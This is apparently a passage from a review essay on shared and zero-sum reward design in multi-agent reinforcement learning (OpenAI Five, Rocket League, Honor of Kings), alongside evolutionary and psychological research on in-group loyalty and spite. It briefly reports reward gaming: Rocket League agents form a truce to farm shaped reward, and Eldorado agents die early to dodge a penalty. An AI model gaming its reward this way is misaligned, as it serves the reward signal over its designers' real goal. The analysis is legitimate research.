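In *RL2*, a student project, Raman, Chillale and colleagues (2025) observed a truce in a game closer to Dota. They trained agents to play Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. A training game ended only when someone scored or nobody had touched the ball for 30 seconds. In some games, the two opponents kept touching the ball to collect reward. This observation is informal, but it supports OpenAI's worry more directly than anything OpenAI published, because both sides were collecting shaped reward instead of trying to win.

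Raman and colleagues also penalized an agent whenever the ball's position and possession favoured its opponent, and they report that this made the agents more aggressive. Challenging an opponent for the ball is good play in Rocket League, so the agents may have been no more aggressive than winning requires.

Some ways of making a reward zero-sum favour destruction more than OpenAI's did. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on a single graphics card to play CodeCraft, in which two players harvest minerals, build drones and try to destroy each other's drones. Each player's strength is the total cost of its drones, adjusted for damage. The reward is the change in

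2 × own strength / (own strength + enemy strength) − 1

The two players' values always add up to zero. When they are equally strong, destroying a given amount of enemy strength earns as much as building the same amount. When a player is twice as strong as its enemy, destroying earns it twice as much as building. Under OpenAI's formula, being ahead does not change this ratio.

The CodeCraft agents almost always attacked immediately instead of investing in their economy. Their developer suspected that training had failed to find slower strategies, or that such strategies don't work in CodeCraft. The reward may have contributed once a player was ahead, but it doesn't explain the early attacks, because the players start out equal and the reward initially favours building and destroying equally.

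### Whether full sharing worked best

OpenAI expected a fully shared reward to be best in the end but did not test this. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested many degrees of sharing in agents that belonged to a team within a larger population. Each agent had three weights, which together made up its "credo":

reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × everyone's average

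The weights add up to 1. Team spirit is the special case in which ω is 0 and φ equals τ.

OpenAI's full formula also fits this pattern if we allow negative weights. With two teams of equal size, the enemy average is twice everyone's average minus the team's own average. Substituting this into OpenAI's formula gives

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + (1 + τ) × team average − 2 × everyone's average

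OpenAI Five's heroes had a weight of −2 on the average reward of all ten players. Radke and colleagues used only weights of zero or more, so none of their agents gained directly from another agent's loss.

In their main test, six agents in three teams of two played a game called Cleanup. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations of weights, with eight training runs for each. They describe four in detail.

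| Weight on self, team, everyone | Average reward | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four cleaned and two picked |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two cleaned and four picked |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two cleaned full-time |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two cleaned and four picked |

Completely selfish agents did worst. Sharing everything among all six agents was much better, but adding a little self-interest raised the average by a third. Sharing everything worked better within a team of two, which was also among the five best settings.

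A fully shared reward was still the right goal for the group. If two of the four cleaners had switched to picking, all six agents would have received more reward. Instead, the agents settled into a routine that gave each of them a fairly high reward and did not find the better one. Under full sharing among six, an agent that picks an apple receives only a sixth of a point. With weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on everyone, it receives a third of a point, which makes the benefit of picking easier to notice. Radke and colleagues likewise suspect that credit assignment became harder as more agents shared rewards.

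This is the difficulty that OpenAI tried to avoid by starting with low team spirit. Radke and colleagues' result is a reason to avoid starting with full sharing, but they kept the weights fixed throughout each run, so they did not test whether agents could learn with some self-interest and then switch to full sharing. In a follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), the agents adjust their own weights during training, using one policy to choose the weights and another to choose actions.

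Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a purely shared reward was not best. But they mixed it with a different kind of individual reward. Each agent had a preferred way of doing the task, such as an existing hunting strategy, and earned reward for following it:

reward = α × shared task reward + (1 − α) × reward for following its preference

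They calculated how large α must be for an agent to stick with the action that is best for the team. Suppose another action would score 2 points higher on the agent's own preference but 3 points lower for the team. The agent has no reason to switch if α is above 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. Agents can therefore keep some private interests without having a reason to deviate from the team's best strategy.

In one experiment, four predators had to surround a prey on a grid of 100 squares. Durugkar and colleagues searched for the best values of α over 34 training runs. These were low, between 0.09 and 0.35, and the predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, which the researchers describe as more than twice as good as their strongest baseline. In another experiment, four agents each chose one note of a chord, and only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations were valid. The best values of α were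 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and the agents earned more than three times as much shared reward as agents trained on the shared reward alone.

Three of the four hunting preferences came from strategies that could already catch the prey, so the individual reward partly worked by helping the predators learn to hunt. OpenAI's rewards for gold and experience had a similar purpose. But that help can't be the whole explanation, because an intermediate α also beat a purely shared reward when the preference was for random moves, which made the predators worse overall.

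The best weights in both experiments differed from agent to agent. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small mathematical example of why different weights can help. Two agents each choose a position on a line, and the team does best if they are a certain distance apart with their midpoint at zero. Each agent also has two guiding objectives, one pulling it towards +1 and the other towards −1. If both agents weight these objectives identically, the team's best possible result is −1.5625. With suitable separate weights, it is −1.5. If the agents swap those weights, the result falls to −1.75, which is worse than with identical weights, so different weights help only when they match what each agent can contribute.

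OpenAI used the same team spirit value for all five heroes. A support might have learned faster if its value had been higher than that of the teammate it supported. The 2026 example makes this plausible, but it is far too simple to show that using different values would work in Dota.

### When sharing leads to self-sacrifice

At team spirit 1, a hero has a reason to accept any loss that brings its teammates a larger gain. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, looked at how much sharing it takes before agents start making such sacrifices. They used the formula

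reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × everyone's total reward

and varied λ from 0 to 1.

Their first test was based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents earned 10 each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 15 and the other earned nothing. One of the agents had a third option, which gave it nothing and its partner 21, only one point more than the two earned in total by cooperating.

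With λ at 0.3 or below, both agents defected. From 0.4 to 0.8, they cooperated. At 0.9 and above, the agent with the third option sacrificed itself, giving up 10 points to raise the total by 1. The payoffs alone imply slightly higher thresholds for these two changes, 0.5 and about 0.91.

Under OpenAI's formula, a team of two would start to cooperate at a team spirit of about 0.67. At about 0.95, one player would give up 10 points so that the other could gain 11. In a team of five, the same sacrifice would require a team spirit above 0.98. Rerun, whose team spirit stopped at 0.8, would therefore not have rewarded this sacrifice, but the run that beat OG would have.

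Ivanov and colleagues then trained agents in two richer games, repeating each experiment three times. In Eldorado, two agents gather food and water and can attack each other to steal supplies. They succeed if they survive for 1,000 steps. Selfish agents attacked each other and survived for about 800 steps on average. With one learning method, agents that fully shared their rewards lived longer on average, but one of them collected all the resources at the other's expense. Both survived when λ was lower, and the best result came at 0.5. With a second learning method, the agents shared the resources even when rewards were fully shared, and began fighting only when λ fell to 0.3.

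Simply giving each agent the combined reward failed badly in Eldorado because of the game's particular rules. An agent lost a point when either agent died, but it stopped receiving rewards once its own turn in the game ended, so it could avoid the penalty for its partner's death by dying first. Ivanov and colleagues solved this by having each agent estimate its partner's future reward instead of waiting to receive it.

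Full sharing produced the highest total in their other game, Harvest, where five agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Selfish agents stripped the trees and collected about 200 apples per game. Fully sharing agents left some apples so that more would grow back, and collected more than 800, though they divided the apples less equally.

An unequal split of the reward is not a problem in Dota, because a hero with no gold still wins the match along with its teammates. It matters a great deal when agents serve different people. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because that shortens the average journey. A fully shared reward would favour this even though the car's passengers never arrive.

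### How sharing agents treat outsiders

The credo experiments also tested how agents treat those outside the group that shares rewards. Radke and colleagues put 25 agents into five teams and repeatedly paired them to play the prisoner's dilemma. In the basic version, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained 5. Each agent could see its partner's team before choosing, so it could have cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else.

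Selfish agents defected against everyone. Agents that shared all their rewards within their teams, and none with other teams, quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. Almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, even though Radke and colleagues had calculated that such an agent does better by defecting unless at least a third of its partners are teammates. In this experiment, only a fifth were.

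The researchers suggest that sharing made rewards less variable, and that success with teammates gave the agents a strong push towards cooperating in general. If so, the agents extended a habit learned inside the group to outsiders. The researchers also varied the chance of meeting a teammate and how much reward an agent gave up by cooperating. Fully team-focused agents learned to cooperate in only five of the nine versions, and they cooperated less when helping meant giving up more reward.

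Enemy subtraction would have made this generosity much harder to learn. With only two teams, an agent that helped an outsider would lower its own team's total final reward by 6 points, because the agent would give up 1 and the other team's gain of 5 would be subtracted. Without subtraction, the team loses only 1. Radke and colleagues did not test enemy subtraction.

In other experiments, agents cooperated within a group while harming an outsider, even without enemy subtraction. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) divided agents into random groups at the start of each training game and randomly chose how much reward each agent shared with the others in its group. The agents received only a noisy version of this information, so they had to judge from one another's behaviour who was likely to cooperate. He then tested them with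 completely selfish rewards.

The training had a lasting effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Baker's agents cooperated with each other and punished partners who defected, while agents trained in the ordinary selfish way always defected. In Prisoner's Buddy, a five-player game, each player picks a partner. Two players who pick each other earn 2 points each, and a player whose choice isn't returned loses 2. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole game, while selfishly trained agents formed no pairs.

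Uncertainty about loyalties was important for learning to reciprocate. Agents trained with fully shared rewards and complete information never learned to do so. OpenAI Five faced much the same conditions late in training, so it did not have to learn whom to trust.

Baker's most relevant experiment is Oasis, in which three agents compete for food that can sustain only two. They can attack one another, and an agent that dies returns after 100 steps. When agents were trained selfishly, deaths were frequent and spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with Baker's method died less often and earned more on average, but in some versions up to 90% of the deaths in a game fell on a single agent, because the other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept it away from the food.

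Neither Baker nor Radke and colleagues rewarded agents for an outsider's losses in these experiments, yet outsiders fared very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could help an outsider at a small cost. In Oasis, feeding the outsider meant that one of the allies would starve. Sharing within a group let agents act together, but whether they did so against an outsider seems to have depended on what they were competing for. A Dota match resembles Oasis in that one side can succeed only at the other's expense.

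Baker later tried adding negative weights, so that some agents gained when others lost. He reports that this made the agents learn to track one another's reputations much more reliably. An agent that may meet someone who gains from its losses has more reason to remember how others behave. He gives no figures, so this is only weak evidence of the combined effect of sharing and opposition.

### The reward in Honor of Kings

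Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent modeled their reward on OpenAI Five's when they trained agents for Honor of Kings, a game of the same type as Dota 2. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes these agents, which play one-against-one matches. The reward is zero-sum because it subtracts each side's average reward from the other's. Each side has only one hero, so there are no teammates to share rewards with.

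Tencent's system for five-against-five matches is a closer comparison. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists all of the system's rewards but mentions neither team spirit nor enemy subtraction. The rewards still encourage some of the same behaviour. A hero earns 1 point for killing an enemy hero, loses 1 for dying, and also earns reward for damaging enemy heroes, whereas OpenAI deducted 0.6 points for a kill.

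A hero in Tencent's system also earns 1 point for an assist, which means helping a teammate make a kill. A hero that weakens an enemy and leaves the final blow to a teammate therefore earns as much as the teammate, apart from the gold and experience. This reduces the incentive to steal kills without averaging all the team's rewards. The drawback is that designers have to think of each kind of help in advance, whereas team spirit rewards anything that makes a teammate better off.

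The system played with 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17. It won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 public matches against top-ranked players. One professional coach called its way of dividing resources "a bit weird but effective" and noticed that copying some of its play slightly increased his team's gold and experience.

If the system trained without team spirit, designers can get excellent teamwork by rewarding specific kinds of help. But the developers may have used sharing or subtraction without mentioning it in the paper, especially since Tencent's earlier agents used a zero-sum reward. The paper also doesn't compare reward formulas, so we can't tell from the win rate which parts of the reward mattered.

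### Rocket League's separate settings

Hobbyists who train Rocket League bots have turned OpenAI's two adjustments into separate settings. The clearest account is the *RLGym PPO Guide* by a programmer known as Zealan. RLGym is free software for training these bots, and *Training an Agent*, part of its official documentation, is adapted from Zealan's guide. His code uses OpenAI's formula but multiplies the opponents' average reward by a setting, here called k, before subtracting it. Setting k to 1, the usual value, gives the same result as OpenAI's formula, while setting it to 0 leaves only team spirit. For two teams of equal size, the players' final rewards add up to 1 − k times their total raw reward, so the game is zero-sum only when k is exactly 1.

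The extra setting also changes how much an opponent has to lose to justify a sacrifice. Lowering k from 1 to 0.5, for example, doubles the loss required. A designer can therefore make this kind of trade less attractive without changing how teammates share reward. However, lowering k also gives the two teams some common interest again, and so a possible reason for a truce.

Zealan writes that every good bot he has seen used zero-sum rewards for at least some events. He advises against making every reward zero-sum, because doing so with some rewards slowed learning in his tests. His rule is to subtract an opponent's reward only if the opponent's success is something a player should try to prevent. The rule covers rewards for ramming another car and for collecting boost, the fuel that makes cars go faster. Subtracting an opponent's reward for practising a way of rolling in the air would only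 add noise, because a player doesn't need to prevent it.

Zealan applies the same reasoning to timing. He says zero-sum rewards don't help while bots can barely reach the ball, and he recommends making rewards for advanced tricks zero-sum only once the bots are good enough to defend against those tricks. OpenAI seems to have subtracted all the enemy's rewards from the start. If he is right, OpenAI's heroes might have learned faster with a more selective penalty that grew during training.

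He recommends eventually raising team spirit to 1, as OpenAI did, because bots trained without reward sharing tend to fight their own teammates for the ball. But he warns that a high setting early on greatly slows learning, which fits OpenAI's ablation.

All this comes from one developer's experience, and Zealan labels the section on zero-sum rewards as unfinished. He gives no measurements showing how much learning slowed or whether bots trained with a weaker penalty played less aggressively. Still, he reports training with and without subtraction for particular rewards, which OpenAI did not try.

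The best-documented community bots for Rocket League don't isolate the effect of reward. *Necto*, the project page for bots trained to play matches of one, two and three players a side, places the first version at around Diamond, a middling-to-good rank. Its successor, Nexto, reached roughly the top 1% of players or better in all three formats. According to *Lucy-SKG* (2023), Nexto used similar rewards to Necto but weighted them differently, and it also had a larger network and a different way of choosing actions. Any of these changes could account for the improvement.

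## Evolutionary models and human experiments on group loyalty and hostility

Long before OpenAI wrote loyalty within groups and hostility between them into a reward, biologists and economists asked why natural selection would produce individuals that make sacrifices for their own side or accept a loss to hurt the other. Their models start with payoffs such as food or offspring and work out which preferences survive. OpenAI's engineers instead chose the preferences, deciding how much each hero should value its teammates and enemies. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, then found behaviour that earned more of that reward. Evolutionary models therefore can't explain where OpenAI Five's preferences came from, but they do show when such preferences are advantageous and how strong selection would make them.

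### Payoffs relative to rivals

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, arrived at a rule very much like enemy subtraction. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that no rare newcomer can displace once the whole population has adopted it. Biologists had usually assumed an infinite population, in which one individual has no effect on the average. In a finite population, a newcomer can get ahead either by raising its own payoff or by lowering everyone else's. Selection then favours whatever maximizes

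own payoff − average payoff of everyone else

Schaffer called the resulting behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it grows stronger as the population shrinks. Suppose an individual gives up 1 point to make one rival lose more. In a population of N, the others' average falls by the rival's loss divided by N − 1, so the individual gains relative to that average only if the rival loses more than N − 1 points. The rival must lose more than 99 points in a population of 100, more than 9 in a population of ten, and more than 1 in a population of two.

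Schaffer's formula subtracts the average payoff of everyone else, so in a ten-player match a teammate's gain would lower a hero's score just as an enemy's would. OpenAI subtracted only the enemies' average.

The two formulas are the same at team spirit 1 if we count teams instead of heroes. Each hero's final reward is then its own team's average minus the enemy team's average, which is Schaffer's rule for a population of two. His model predicts the most spite in this case because two is the smallest population in which rivalry is possible.

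The subtraction would have had the same effect on almost any game. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) considers two-player games that treat both players alike. Subtracting the other player's payoff from each player's own always makes such a game zero-sum, even if the players originally had much to gain from each other. Suppose each player can spend 1 point to give both players 2. A player that cares only about its own payoff will do this and gain 1. But the rival gains 2, so the player's lead shrinks by 1, and a player rewarded for its lead will refuse. If both refuse, each gets nothing, whereas each would have gained 3 points if both had spent.

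OpenAI Five's heroes shared the incentive to harm rivals found in Schaffer's model, but it came from a different source. In the model, harming a rival benefits an individual because the rival then leaves fewer descendants. A hero's position relative to its enemies mattered only because OpenAI had put it in the reward.

### How local the competition is

Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, a thesis whose chapter on spite he published with the biologist Stuart West, explains why small populations favour spite and why population size alone is a poor guide to it. He starts from Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Selection favours a behaviour if

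R × B > C

where C is the cost to the individual that acts, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is how closely the two are related. Relatedness here is relative to the average competitor. It is positive if the recipient carries more of the actor's genes than the average competitor does, and negative if it carries fewer. Harm is a negative benefit, so harming a negatively related individual makes the left side positive, and selection can favour paying for it.

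An individual's relatedness to all members of its population, including itself, must average zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its average relatedness to the others in a population of N is −1/(N − 1), the same weight that Schaffer's rule gives them. This is close to zero unless the population is small, which is why Hamilton dismissed spite as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

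Gardner replies that the relevant population consists only of those an individual competes with. Some male fig wasps have no wings, so they hatch, compete for mates and die inside a single fig. Some of these males have mandibles that can behead a rival. The species may be enormous, but a male gains nothing by outdoing wasps in other figs.

He works out the effect for bacteria that release toxins against other strains. Making the toxin is costly, and the producer's own clones are immune. If clones make up a share k of the local group, and a share a of all competition takes place within that group, a producer's relatedness to the other strain is

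R = −ak / (1 − ak)

The table applies this to a group that is half clones and half another strain, with toxin producers rare in the wider population.

| Share of competition that is local | Relatedness to the other strain | Loss to victims that offsets a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No loss is enough |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

The last row matches OpenAI's reward at team spirit 1. A bacterium's clones have the same weight as the bacterium itself, and its rivals have an equal negative weight. OpenAI's weights of 0.2 on the hero, 0.2 on each teammate and −0.2 on each enemy have the same proportions. This makes sense because a Dota match is an entirely local contest between two teams of equal size, so no third team benefits if both lose gold.

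Few situations outside games are so closed. Two delivery companies whose robots obstruct each other would lose customers to a third, which lowers a in Gardner's terms. Using OpenAI's formula in such a setting would give a rival's losses more weight in the robots' reward than competition between the companies could justify. The Rocket League programmers who multiply the subtracted term by a number below 1 in effect lower the same weight.

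In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a bacterium that can infect people. They divided each population among six tubes. To make competition local, they started the next generation with the same number of colonies from every tube, so a strain could gain only at the expense of others in its own tube. To make competition more global, they mixed the tubes before taking colonies, so a tube that had grown well contributed more. Some tubes contained one strain, and others both a toxin producer and a strain the toxin could kill.

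Toxin producers did better when competition was local, and better in mixed tubes than in tubes of a single strain, where the toxin had no victims. In the same study's mathematical model of mixed tubes, producers spread under entirely local competition whenever the toxin reduces its victims' growth more than the producers' growth. This condition again matches OpenAI's exchange rate at team spirit 1. As an exception to Gardner's pattern, producers in the model can also spread under global competition if they are already common enough, because the survivors that benefit from the victims' deaths are then often producers.

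### How hard selection makes groups fight

The bacteria in these models act almost as a single player, because clones share all their genes. Members of a human group do not, and each would prefer the others to do the fighting. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, include this conflict of interest. Two groups of n players compete for a prize. Each player chooses how much effort to spend, and its group's chance of winning is

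own group's total effort / both groups' total effort

Every member of the winning group receives Q, and every player, winner or loser, pays for its own effort.

Purely selfish players would each spend Q/4n. Under Schaffer's rule, the stable amount is slightly higher, Q/(4n − 2). With five players a side, that is 5.6% of the prize instead of 5%. The increase is small because fighting harder has two effects on a player's relative position that nearly cancel. It hurts the enemy, but it also helps teammates who spent nothing extra, and in this model teammates are rivals too.

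Konrad and Morath then ask which preferences would lead players to choose the stable amount. They let each player maximize

own payoff + α × teammates' total − s × enemies' total

where α measures altruism towards the group and s measures spite towards the other group. Every combination on the following line is evolutionarily stable:

α = 1/((2n − 1)(n − 1)) − s × n/(n − 1)

For teams of five, this becomes α = 1/36 − 1.25s. A player could have α = 1/36 and no spite, s = 1/45 and no altruism, or a mixture. Altruism and spite both make a player fight harder, and selection acts only on how hard it fights, so a player with more of one must have less of the other.

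This result doesn't depend on family ties or on players recognizing who is altruistic, and it holds even if the groups are reshuffled every generation. Both preferences are weaker in larger groups.

If we divide the weights in OpenAI's reward by the hero's weight on itself, the reward has the same form as this utility. The next table shows the results of using the divided weights in Konrad and Morath's contest. The last two columns give each player's effort as a share of the prize.

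| Team spirit | Altruism (α) | Spite (s) | Effort with enemy subtraction | Effort without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 28% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |

Enemy subtraction doubles the effort at every setting, and raising team spirit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by five. With enemy subtraction and a team spirit of 1, each player puts in effort worth half the prize for an even chance of winning it, so on average nobody gains from the contest. At team spirit 1, altruism is also 36 times, and spite 45 times, the largest value that would be stable under selection.

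That gap exists partly because OpenAI chose to treat teammates as allies, whereas evolution in this model makes them competitors. The table also doesn't show that OpenAI Five fought too hard, because effort in the model uses up something of lasting value, while nothing a Dota team spends has value after the match.

Konrad and Morath's result also limits what we can learn about motives from behavior, because in their contest a player that fights out of loyalty puts in exactly the same effort as one that fights out of spite. When OpenAI Five's heroes left a tower to chase OG's defenders, the reason could equally have been the value they placed on their own team's success or on the enemy's losses.

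Konrad and Morath's later paper, *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013), applies Schaffer's rule to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can either divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that self-interested players would accept. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's rewards to discourage truces in a similar way.

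### Altruism and war in simulated populations

Konrad and Morath assume that the groups are already in conflict, whereas Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, let conflict evolve. They simulated 20 groups of early human foragers, each with 26 members of the same generation. Two inherited traits determined how a member behaved. Altruists gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that their whole group shared, and non-altruists gave up nothing. Parochial members were hostile to other groups, and tolerant members were willing to trade with them. Only members who were both parochial and altruistic would fight, because fighting meant risking death for the group.

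Each generation, every group met another. The probability of a peaceful meeting was the share of tolerant members in one group multiplied by the share in the other. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant member could gain up to 0.026 from trade. A hostile meeting could lead to war, which was more likely when the groups' numbers of fighters were more unequal.

Suppose fighters make up 60% of one group and 40% of the other, while tolerant members make up 30% and 50%. A meeting between the groups turns hostile 85% of the time, and a hostile meeting leads to war 20% of the time. The group with more fighters wins 60% of these wars, and the rest are draws. Whether a war is won or drawn, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If one group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places.

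Neither altruism nor hostility does well alone. An altruist gets back less than a tenth of what it gives up, so non-altruists have more children in a peaceful population. A hostile member who won't fight loses the gains from trade and gets nothing in return. The two traits can spread together because groups with many fighters tend to defeat groups with few and then repopulate the losers' land.

In the simulation described in Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), each run lasted 50,000 generations and began with an entirely tolerant, non-altruistic population. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were fighters and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were fighters and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population sometimes switched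 between them in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

The warlike state lasted even though only about 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of an estimate Choi and Bowles cite from archaeology and studies of foraging societies. Wars became less common when nearly everyone was a fighter, because evenly matched groups left each other alone. Larger groups and more migration made fighters rarer, since both made the groups more alike.

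The simulation shows only that loyalty and hostility could have evolved together. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes like the ones in their model exist, and they point out that upbringing and teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. Group loyalty could also arise without war. Fu, Tarnita and Christakis (2012) modelled people who move between groups and imitate successful behaviour, and derived conditions under which they come to favour their own group without explicit conflict between groups.

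Together, OpenAI Five's team spirit and zero-sum reward also make some sacrifices worthwhile that neither would alone, such as giving up 50 gold to cost an enemy 100. A hero at team spirit 1 gets more reward by making the sacrifice, and selfish teammates can't outcompete it because the five heroes on a team share one set of parameters. A fighter in the simulation, by contrast, would usually have more children if it stopped fighting, and the trait survives only because whole groups replace one another.

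The peaceful state lasts because tolerant members of both groups gain from trade. It has no counterpart under OpenAI's reward, because subtracting the other team's reward cancels any gain that both teams share equally.

### Arbitrary groups

Choi and Bowles suggest that their model explains an earlier experiment in Papua New Guinea, in which people could pay to punish someone for treating another person ungenerously. Participants punished members of another language group more heavily if the victim belonged to their own. Each unit of punishment cost the punisher 1 and the target 3, so punishing an outsider improved the position of the punisher's group relative to the outsider's. A hero with OpenAI's reward would pay to punish an opponent on these terms whenever team spirit was above 0.5.

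Language groups, however, have histories that may give them good reasons to distrust each other. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tried to remove every such reason. They asked British schoolboys of 14 and 15 to estimate the number of dots on a screen, or to say whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him privately that his answers had determined his group. The boys did not know who else was in their group and never met as groups.

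Each boy then divided money between two anonymous boys, identified only by a code number and a group, and could not give any to himself. He had to choose one pair of amounts from a row of 13, and the researchers designed the rows so that different aims conflicted. For example, a row might run from 7 for a member of his own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each, to 19 for his own group's member and 25 for the other. The last pair gives the most to his own group and the most overall, but the first gives his own group the biggest lead.

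The boys favoured their own group, and the difference between what each group received influenced their choices most. They were willing to give their own group less if that left the other group further behind. They did not always go to the extreme, and fairness also affected their choices.

Under OpenAI's reward, a hero would always choose 7 points for a teammate and 1 for an enemy. Each step along the row gives the teammate one more point and the enemy two more, and no level of team spirit makes a teammate's point worth two of an enemy's. If the reward didn't subtract the enemy's points, a hero would choose 19 and 25 at any team spirit above 0. The choice in this task therefore depends on the subtraction, not on the level of team spirit. Some of the boys also chose as if the other group's points counted against them, though nobody had promised them anything for beating that group.

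Later studies have found this favouritism fairly reliably. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, summarize a 2017 review of more than four decades of experiments, in which people discriminated more when researchers gave the group a sense of common fate or encouraged competitiveness, and less when researchers emphasized equality. Most participants were students in rich countries, but Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism of varying strength in every country they studied.

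Researchers have recently disputed whether groups cause the effect at all. Two boys in the Klee group had supposedly both preferred Klee's paintings, so the original design can't separate the effect of belonging to the same group from that of being alike. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, repeated the task without mentioning groups. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, participants learned only whether another person's estimate, taste in paintings or coin flip had matched their own. They still divided money unequally, and in one set of tests they gave 43.1% more to people whose answers matched theirs.

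In *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey reports that a direct comparison of 476 people, half of them assigned to groups, produced broadly similar results in both halves. He adds that he and Deschrijver don't claim that group identity is unimportant. In the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), he suggests that noticing a difference from another person may set off a mildly unpleasant conflict signal in the brain.

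If similarity explains much of the effect, Tajfel's experiments are less relevant to OpenAI Five than they seem, because the network distinguished allies from enemies by their team label rather than by their similarity to itself.

Another difference from OpenAI Five is that the boys in the arbitrary groups had no prize to compete for. Tajfel and Turner (1979) contrast these groups with the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's summer camp studies, in which organizers set two groups of boys against each other in contests that only one group could win. They conclude that a real contest is often enough to produce discrimination but isn't necessary for it. OpenAI Five's situation was much closer to the camp studies, since a Dota match has exactly one winner.

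### Separating help from harm

In Tajfel's rows, people had to choose between giving their own group more and keeping the other group behind. They could not help their own group without affecting the other. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, designed a game in which players could do so.

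Two groups of three people played, and each person received ten tokens. A player could keep a token for 2 units of money or put it in one of two pools. A token in the helping pool paid 1 unit to every member of the player's group, including the player. A token in the harming pool did the same and also took 1 unit from every member of the other group. Both pools cost the player the same amount, so a player could hurt the other group at no extra cost.

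The table shows what each choice would be worth to a player with OpenAI's reward, adapted to teams of three.

| Use of a token | Player's own money | Each teammate | Each opponent | Final reward at team spirit 0 | Final reward at team spirit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Helping pool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harming pool | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

A player with this reward would never use the helping pool, because the harming pool is worth one point more at every level of team spirit. The harming pool is also worth more than keeping the token whenever team spirit is above 0.

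People did almost exactly the opposite, putting nearly everything they contributed into the helping pool. When group members could talk among themselves before playing, they contributed more to helping but not to harming. In a comparison game that offered only the harming pool, people did contribute to it. Most of them probably wanted to help their own group and had no other way to do it, but an observer who saw only that game might have concluded that they wanted to hurt the other group.

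OpenAI Five was always in the same position as players in the comparison game, because subtracting the enemy team's reward turned every raw point for one team into a loss for the other. The network never had to choose between helping its team harmlessly and helping it at the enemy's expense, so its training could not have taught it to prefer the harmless option. Halevy and colleagues showed that people's loyalty can be separated from hostility, but their result gives no reason to expect the same of a policy trained on a reward that ties the two together.

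One explanation for the apparent contradiction between Tajfel's experiments and Halevy's game is that people find it easier to leave another group with less than to take something away from it. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) tested this with football fans and supporters of political parties in *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" in Intergroup Conflict Between Natural Groups*. People were generally reluctant to harm the other side, even a real rival, unless they had moral objections to it. Stronger enmity made them less willing to help it. In Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky experiment, a boy could widen the gap between the groups just by giving the other group less.

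Under OpenAI's formula, keeping an enemy from earning 100 gold raises a hero's final reward as much as making that enemy lose health worth the same number of points. The formula also doesn't distinguish harm that a hero intends from harm that follows from helping its team. Among people, the second kind may be common. *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* proposes that conflicts can start and escalate because people care about prosperity and fairness within their own group, with no wish to hurt anyone outside it.

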